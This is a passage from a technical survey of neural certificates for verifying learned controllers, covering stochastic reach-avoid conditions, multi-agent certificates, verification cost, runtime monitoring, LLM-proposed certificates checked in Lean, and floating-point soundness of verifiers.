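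The bound depends strongly on the shape of V. In the small system, dividing |x| + 1.5·|y| by 2.5 gives a function that is at most 1 on initial states and at least 1.2 on unsafe ones. This guarantees a success probability of only about 17 per cent, although the system has no noise and always succeeds. Raising the function to the 17th power increases its smallest value on unsafe states to about 22 and the guarantee to 95 per cent. The function still decreases everywhere outside the goal, though by extremely little in some places. A neural network can learn a steep function like this one, which a low-degree polynomial often cannot represent.

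### Choosing the conditions

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several sets of conditions for random systems. One set uses two functions. The first is at least 1 on unsafe states, and its expected value never rises within the safe set. The second is a ranking function, which falls by at least ε on average until the run reaches the goal. The probability of success is at least 1 minus the first function's initial value.

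The two-function condition can be too strict. It constrains the first function even inside the goal, so it proves that the system stays safe forever. If Gaussian noise acts at every step and the safe set is bounded, every run eventually leaves that set. The condition then guarantees nothing, even if almost every run reaches the goal first. Cao and colleagues recommend the condition for tasks in which the run ends at the goal or can stay there.

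The supermartingale certificate above avoids this problem because it does not constrain what happens after arrival. However, its proof assumes a region that the system can never leave, whatever the noise. Under additive Gaussian noise, no bounded region has this property, so the certificate has to be valid over an unbounded space, which is difficult to check for a neural network.

A variant requires V to shrink on average by a fixed factor γ < 1 instead of a fixed amount. V must also be at least some δ > 0 outside the goal, so it still falls on average by at least (1 − γ)·δ there, and any such certificate also satisfies the additive condition.

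Another condition uses a single function v that gives a lower bound on the probability of success. The function is at most 1 on the goal, at most 0 on unsafe states, and elsewhere no higher than its expected value at the next step. Cao and colleagues report that this condition is necessary and sufficient if no run can stay in the safe set forever without reaching the goal. Without that assumption, the condition would not be sufficient, because a system that stands still outside the goal satisfies it with v = 1 but never reaches the goal.

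A deadline removes this difficulty. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate function for each number of steps left before the deadline. With no steps left, the probability of success is 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. With i steps left, it is 1 on the goal, 0 on unsafe states, and elsewhere equal to the expected probability of success at the next state with i − 1 steps left. A system that stays still outside the goal therefore has a success probability of 0 for every deadline.

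The certificates of Mazouz and colleagues approximate these probabilities from below with polynomials and subtract the approximation errors from the final bound. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds the certificate and the controller together, so the method does not use reinforcement learning. Mazouz and colleagues argue that a single function for all times has to be more complex, which requires larger neural networks that are hard to verify. Their method instead needs several functions, and either polynomial dynamics or an enclosure of the dynamics.

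If only safety matters, limiting the guarantee to a fixed number of steps also helps when noise is unbounded. In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) train a function B that is never negative, at most γ on initial states and at least 1 on unsafe ones. If its expected value rises by at most β per step, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − (γ + β·H). With γ = 0.02 and β = 0.001, this lower bound is 93 per cent for 50 steps but falls to zero at 980 steps.

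For a vehicle model, a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons gave a guarantee of 87 per cent, while sum-of-squares optimisation gave 0 per cent or ran out of computing resources. The method certifies a fixed system and does not train a controller.

### Proving the conditions during training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification for systems that follow a stochastic differential equation, which adds noise to the ordinary equation of motion at every instant. The proofs therefore also cover the time between control steps, although they assume that the controller acts continuously.

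The certificate conditions are similar to those for discrete time, with β in place of λ, and the success probability is again at least 1 − 1/β. Instead of comparing two steps, they require the average rate of change of V to be negative outside the goal and unsafe sets. With one state variable, drift f and noise strength g, this rate is

f·V′ + ½·g²·V″.

The second term appears because noise moves the state in both directions, and where V curves upwards, the increases outweigh the decreases. For example, if f = −x, g = σx and V = x², the rate is (σ² − 2)·x². V falls on average only if σ² is below 2, although the system without noise always moves towards 0. Kong and colleagues use smooth networks instead of ReLUs because the rate includes the second derivative of V.

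One method divides the state space into cells and calculates bounds on the certificate V and its rate of change that hold throughout each cell. The loss adds up the worst violations that these bounds allow. If the loss reaches zero, every condition holds in every cell, and the certificate needs no further verification.

The method splits cells whose bounds are too loose, starting with those that have the largest possible violations, and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions easily. If a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

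Kong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trains on samples and verifies cells afterwards. On an inverted pendulum with a fixed, previously trained controller, the new method used 9,227 cells instead of 49,306 but took 423 seconds instead of 129. The other tests used systems with linear drift and noise that grows with the state. With two variables, the new method took 14 seconds and the earlier one took 54. With three, the earlier method ran out of memory. The new method took 11 minutes for three variables, 71 minutes for four and almost 32 hours for five, each time with a guarantee of 95 per cent.

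The same loss can train the controller and the certificate together. Reinforcement learning can provide the starting controller, but does not have to. For four systems with two or three state variables, Kong and colleagues obtained a guarantee of 95 per cent, and all simulated runs succeeded. The most realistic example was the XV-15, a tiltrotor aircraft that has to change from near-hover to forward flight. Its model has three state variables, and training took about 23 hours.

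For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They train the whole certificate, then adjust only its last layer by linear programming so that all the sampled states satisfy the conditions. With a million samples, this took about 94 seconds for a system with ten variables. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions fail on at most 0.013 per cent of the states under the sampling distribution. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular probability of success, because a run might pass through the states where the conditions fail.

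### Certificates for several agents

A single certificate for a team of robots or a line of vehicles would need every agent's state as input, which quickly makes verification too difficult. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) instead gives each agent its own controller, Lyapunov function and barrier function.

Each agent's controller and barrier function use the agent's own state and the states of a limited number of its nearest neighbours within sensing range, but its Lyapunov function Vᵢ depends only on the agent's own state. An agent's neighbours can change as the agents move.

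In their continuous-time conditions, one agent's Lyapunov function may rise temporarily because of its neighbours, as long as the influences balance out overall. For two agents, the conditions might be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

If V₂ is large, V₁ can rise for a while. But adding the two inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both functions approach zero exponentially. If the coefficients were −1 and 2 instead of −2 and 1, the sum could grow without limit.

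For any number of agents, the coefficients form a matrix Λ. Its off-diagonal entries must be non-negative, and all its eigenvalues must have negative real parts. By a theorem about such matrices, there are then positive weights for which the weighted sum of all the Vᵢ decreases exponentially. An agent that moves out of range only removes a non-negative term from the right-hand side, so the argument still holds when neighbours change.

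The safety argument is similar. Each barrier function hᵢ is negative on agent i's unsafe states, and its rate of change must be at least a weighted sum of its own value and the values of the neighbours' barrier functions, with nonnegative weights on the neighbours. If hᵢ drops to 0 while the other functions are at least 0, this sum is at least 0, so hᵢ cannot fall below 0. Barrier functions that all start at or above 0 therefore stay there.

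The verifier works with a discrete-time model, so Zhou and colleagues add safety margins to both conditions. One part of each margin covers movement between time steps and grows with the step length. The other is again L·d, where d is now the error of a neural network that approximates the dynamics. They measure d only at grid points. Unless the error also has a known limit between those points, the proof applies to the approximation and not necessarily to the true system.

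The conditions as printed also cannot all hold exactly. When every agent is at its target, all the Vᵢ are zero, but the margin still requires them to fall, which is impossible because they cannot be negative. A workable check has to leave out a region around the targets, and would then prove that the agents arrive near them, not that they converge exactly. That is enough if the region fits inside the goal. Similarly, each hᵢ must be at least a small positive number on every state that is not unsafe and negative on every unsafe one. A continuous function cannot jump between these values, so the check must also leave out states near the boundary. Zhou and colleagues do not describe either exception.

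The method was tested on four wheeled robots and on a platoon of vehicles. The robots' controllers were first trained to imitate a hand-designed controller, and the vehicles' controllers were first trained with reinforcement learning. The counterexample-guided loop then retrained both types together with their certificates. In simulation, the robots moved in formation past three obstacles to a target 20 metres away.

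For the platoon, retraining with cooperative certificates slightly increased the average time to collision, from 27.4 to 27.9, but also increased the error in following the desired speed, from 0.38 to 0.43. Certificates that ignored cooperation gave a similar speed error but reduced the time to collision to 24.0.

Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six, but did not finish for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reused the controllers and certificates from the three-vehicle case in platoons of 30 and 300, and report that this needs no further verification.

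Their theorem does not justify this because it requires a different verified agent for every agent in the new system, with matching dynamics and neighbours. Three verified vehicles can therefore cover a platoon of at most three. The theorem allows certificates to transfer from a large system to a smaller one, but not the reverse.

A different argument might work for long platoons. If each vehicle responded only to vehicles ahead of it, Λ would be triangular, and its eigenvalues would be its diagonal entries. Negative diagonal entries would then be enough for a platoon of any length, provided each added vehicle satisfied the same local conditions. In the experiments, however, all vehicles shared their states with one another, so vehicles behind could also influence those in front.

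## The cost of checking a certificate and how far to trust the check

Checking a certificate requires no unrolling, but the verifier has to prove that its conditions hold at every state in the region. In the docking study, the largest query combined the controller, the dynamics and the certificate, and had only about 160 ReLUs and four state variables. Training and verifying one certificate still typically took an hour or more.

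### How the work grows with dimension

A verifier can cover a whole region by splitting it into boxes and proving the conditions in each. If we cut the range of every state variable into ten parts, the docking spacecraft's four variables give 10⁴ boxes. A spacecraft that moves and rotates in three dimensions has twelve variables, which give 10¹² boxes. At a million boxes per second, checking the smaller grid takes a hundredth of a second and checking the larger one takes almost twelve days.

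Ten parts may also be far too few. In the small system (x, y) → (y, x/2), the certificate V = |x| + 1.5·|y| falls by only 0.025 near the state (0.1, 0), at the edge of the goal. If the verifier bounds V separately before and after the step, then on a box of width w with one corner at that state, V is at least 0.1 before the step and at most 0.075 + 1.75w after it. These bounds prove a fall only if w is below 1/70. A uniform grid of boxes that small, over the rectangle containing all states with V ≤ 2.5, has about 82,000 boxes, even with only two variables.

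Practical tools use larger boxes where V falls by more. They can also replace the boxes with the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. In the small system, the fall in V is linear in each quadrant of the plane, so a few linear programs can replace the 82,000 boxes.

### Checking only the boundary

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of linear pieces to check. It uses control barrier functions, which do not assume a fixed controller. At every state on the boundary of the certified set, at least one permitted action must keep the system from leaving the set. A filter can then correct any controller that chooses a different action.

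This condition concerns only the pieces of the network that cross the boundary. The method finds and checks them as follows:

1. Follow a line from a safe sample to an unsafe one until it crosses the boundary, and record the piece at the crossing.
2. Switch one neuron between active and inactive, and solve linear programs to test whether the resulting piece exists and also crosses the boundary.
3. Repeat this for every neuron and every new piece until no more appear.
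4. Check the safety condition on each piece and where pieces meet, with a quick sufficient test first and an exact non-linear check only if that test fails.

During training, a penalty also makes neighbouring boundary samples more likely to activate the same neurons. For a spacecraft rendezvous with six state variables and a network with four layers of eight neurons, the penalty reduced the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set stayed the same size.

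Checking time depends more on the number of boundary pieces than on the number of neurons. A network with two layers of 512 neurons, for a system with two variables, had only 15 boundary pieces. Checking it took 3.3 seconds, compared with 631 seconds for an earlier exact method. For a system with eight variables, checking a network with 3,984 boundary pieces took 22.4 seconds, while the earlier method and the solvers dReal and Z3 each took more than three hours.

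But the number of pieces can rise steeply. In the rendezvous task, widening two layers from 8 to 16 neurons increased the number from 2,753 to 204,175 under a weak penalty. Under the strongest penalty, the wider network still had 13,930 pieces.

Checking only the boundary works in continuous time because a run cannot leave the set without touching its boundary. In discrete time, one step can jump from the inside to the outside, so the verifier has to check the interior as well. Proving that a run reaches the goal also requires V to decrease throughout the certified set outside the goal. Checking only the boundary is therefore not enough for the docking certificates.

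### Training on whole violating regions

Better counterexamples can reduce the number of calls to the verifier. Clement, Pierro and colleagues tried this in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), with a certificate based on the worst future violation of a safety limit. Let h(s) ≤ 0 describe the states within the limit. The exact Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s) is the largest value that h takes along the run from s under a fixed controller. If the limit in the small system is |x| ≤ 3, then h = |x| − 3 and V = max(|x|, |y|) − 3, because every later position is closer to zero than one of the first two.

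Computing V exactly usually requires a grid, so it becomes impractical for many variables. A neural network only has to approximate V well enough to satisfy two conditions:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, then h(s) ≤ 0, and
- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0 at the next state s′.

These conditions prove by one-step induction that the system stays safe, but they do not prove that it reaches its goal. The network does not have to match the true value function, although it may certify fewer states if the match is poor.

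The earlier method trains on single violating states that a gradient-based search finds. When the search finds no more, the method runs a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, which uses variables restricted to 0 or 1 to record which ReLUs are active. The search often misses violations elsewhere in the region, so the method starts these computationally intensive checks too early.

Clement and colleagues instead label random states by whether they violate a condition and train a set of decision trees on them. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the method keeps those that the trees consistently classify as violating. It draws new training states from these boxes and uses only the ones that actually violate a condition. The final proof still requires the verifier.

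The table shows averages over three runs with a time limit of 150 minutes. "Certified" is the share of safe states that the certificate covers. A state counts as safe if a 100-step simulation from it stays within the limits.

| System (variables) | Single points: certified | Regions: certified | Single points: time | Regions: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
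| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart Pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| RoboRacer (4) | none found | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Robot Arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The times varied widely between runs, but the new method was faster on every system. According to the abstract, the certified regions were also larger on every benchmark, but the Cart Pole result contradicts this. Clement and colleagues explain that boxes with sides parallel to the axes fit Cart Pole's curved boundaries poorly. A larger network sometimes made training easier. On the pendulum, widening both layers from 32 to 64 neurons reduced the training rounds from 1,563 to 496.

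The proofs cover a neural approximation of the car's dynamics under a fixed backup controller, a standard linear design with limited output. In simulated races, a filter let another controller drive and switched to the backup when the next state would have left the certified set. The filtered car completed all five runs without a collision, but the backup controller on its own collided in four. If the proof had held for the simulated car, the backup controller could not have collided after starting from a certified state. The verified model assumes a corridor of constant width and no steering delay, so it probably did not match the simulation closely enough.

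### Checking along the path actually taken

A single run visits only a tiny part of the state space. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check a certificate while the system is running. They compare a grid over the whole space with one along a single path. If ten points are enough for the path, an equally fine grid over a six-dimensional cube needs a million.

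Because the future path is unknown, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen look-ahead time. This requires the current state, the dynamics and the limits on the control inputs, but not the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system continues as normal. Otherwise, the monitor finds the linear pieces of the certificate's boundary inside the region and checks them. If any piece fails the check, a backup system takes over.

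The proof requires each check to finish before the next observation and to cover the look-ahead time plus two observation intervals. The warning then comes before the system reaches a state where the certificate fails.

The test was a satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. With look-ahead times of up to 20 seconds, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. This suggests the monitor is fast enough, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time.

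SEEV had run for two hours on one certificate, with eight layers of 16 neurons, without producing an answer. The monitor found violations of that certificate's conditions on 5 of 323 runs with a look-ahead of 4 seconds, and on 164 with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. These violations do not mean that the system had an accident. Some warnings may be unnecessary, because the predicted region also contains states that the system never reaches.

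With this method, unlike with a proof made in advance, nobody knows before launch whether the monitor will raise an alarm. Safety after an alarm depends on the backup system, which Henzinger and colleagues warn may not react in time if the satellite is already close to the boundary. Each check also covers only a limited time, so it cannot prove that a spacecraft will eventually dock unless docking happens within that time.

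### Certificates proposed by a language model

Checking is also easier when the certificate is a short formula instead of a neural network. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the certificate and, where necessary, the controller. The system tests the proposal on samples, then sends each condition either to an SMT solver, which searches for numbers that violate it, or to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can check every step. The language model also writes the Lean proofs and revises them after error messages. It cannot change the statement to be proved, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not weaken the result.

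One of their examples has two state variables, x and y. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Apart from its sign, the proposed barrier function is B = x² + y² − 1. It remains to show that B falls wherever it is 0, which means on the circle x² + y² = 1. There it falls at the rate

2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)·xy + 0.4·(1 + cos x)·y².

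On the circle, the two fractions add up to at least x² + y² = 1. The xy term is at least −0.7, because |xy| is at most 1/2, and the cosine term is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

The SMT solvers could not prove this. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal requires a bounded region, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof.

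The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 63 when the language model received no feedback. Cao and colleagues then ran the SMT solvers and Lean separately on the 81 certificates. The SMT solvers proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, averaging 1.65 seconds, while Lean proved 30, averaging more than eight minutes. For the 40 non-polynomial systems, Lean proved 34 certificates and the SMT solvers proved 18.

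Neither the certificates nor the controllers were neural networks, so these results do not show that Lean could handle a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning. Most of the proofs also depend on the SMT solvers being correct, because the solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 certificates and Lean proved only 43.

### What "verified" means numerically

Cao and colleagues also examined how much earlier results depended on relaxed conditions. Five existing methods verified 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them supported. With no numerical tolerance and no excluded region around the equilibrium, only 11 of the 19 certificates passed. For four of the others, dReal returned "δ-sat", which means that a slightly weakened version of the conditions for a violation can be satisfied, so the certificate may still be valid.

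The docking certificates have very small margins, with ε = 10⁻⁷ and α − β = 10⁻⁵. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, as a back end. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, which is ten times ε. They do not say in their description of the experiments whether they changed this setting.

False counterexamples prolong training but do not make the proofs wrong. A proof can be wrong if the verifier discards a case that contains a real violation because rounding has shifted a bound. For example, an error of 10⁻⁶ could hide a step on which V rises slightly instead of falling by 10⁻⁷, and the argument that the system reaches its goal would then fail.

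The gap of 10⁻⁵ between α and β matters less. The filtered certificates assign the value 1.2 to every unsafe state, so the same proof works with α = 1.2 and a gap of 0.2. To guarantee a fall of ε when the numerical error in the calculated fall is at most η, the check can require a fall of ε + η. The certificates that Wang and colleagues later trained with ε = 10⁻² leave much more room for such errors.

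Rounding also matters when the spacecraft uses a chain of certificates, because it calculates whether N ≤ β before switching controllers. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Near β = 1, a small rounding error could make the spacecraft switch too early, in a state that the next certificate does not cover. Verifying each stage for values of N slightly above β would remove this risk.

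### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Numerical errors can invalidate a verifier's answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved results from a supposedly exact verifier. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network it checks.

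Even a verifier that makes no numerical errors may check a different function from the one the computer runs. Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order varies between graphics processors and software libraries, and may change from one run to the next.

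Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds that are correct for a network computed with real numbers need not hold for the deployed network. They also tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on image classifiers that they had manipulated. Every configuration approved some networks that could behave completely differently on another computer. Some of these classifiers were 98.11 per cent accurate in one computing environment and 0.11 per cent in another.

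This was a test against sabotage, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme differences. The experiments did not include Marabou or controller certificates. For a controller trained without sabotage, the more likely problem is a small error in its output, and a certificate can remain valid despite that error if its disturbance margin is large enough.

Szász and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic gives reliable bounds if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the deployed program. This requires a system that always performs the operations in the same order. Verifying the program code itself is more direct, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks and that earlier studies found many incorrect results.

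### Proofs that another program can check

An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to confirm than a counterexample, so some verifiers also produce a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou. The method uses Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction.

A proof of this kind can show that the small controller's output is at most 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, using a single split on the sign of x. For x ≥ 0, a violation would require 0.5x > 0.6. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, so a violation would imply 0.5 > 0.6, which is false. For x ≤ 0, the same calculation gives 0 > 0.6. The proof consists of a tree with this one split and the weights that produce the contradiction in each branch. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can be a much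 simpler program than the one that does the search.

In the 2022 experiments, some of Marabou's proofs were incorrect even though its verdicts were right, and the proofs did not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two years later, proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proofs can also be very large, because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

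The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate checker that its developers proved correct in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. With this checker, users don't need to trust Marabou's search. The proof it checks still concerns the real-number network and the encoded dynamics, so it does not resolve the differences that Szász and colleagues found.

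### Why a search ends without a certificate

The controller has no certificate if a run from the initial set reaches an unsafe state before the goal, or enters a loop without reaching it. Even a controller that always reaches the goal safely may have none, because the certificate conditions, with V bounded below, imply one limit on the number of steps to the goal that holds for every run. For example, suppose that the state x doubles at every step, runs start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the goal is x ≥ 1. Every run reaches the goal, but runs that start closer to 0 take longer, without limit, so no certificate exists.

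Conversely, if every run reaches the goal safely within T steps, a certificate exists. One is the function V that equals the number of steps left at each state from which the run reaches the goal safely within T steps, and T + 1 at every other state. It satisfies the conditions with β = T, α = T + 1 and ε = 1, but it may be far too complicated for a small neural network to represent.

Training can also miss a certificate that a network of the chosen size could represent. On RoboRacer, training on single points found no certificate in 150 minutes, but region-guided training found one for the same controller with a network of the same size. On the Robot Arm, training on uniformly sampled violations failed after 5,000 rounds, while the region-guided method needed about 2,100.

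Finally, the verifier may run out of time on both correct and incorrect candidates. The run-time monitor showed that the satellite certificate SEEV could not decide in two hours was wrong. But of the 81 certificates that Cao and colleagues verified, the SMT solvers alone left 22 undecided, even with 15 minutes for each condition, and all 22 were correct.

The failed docking trials for starting positions within ±4 metres do not show which of these causes was responsible, because the time limit covered both training and verification, and the loop kept changing the controller.
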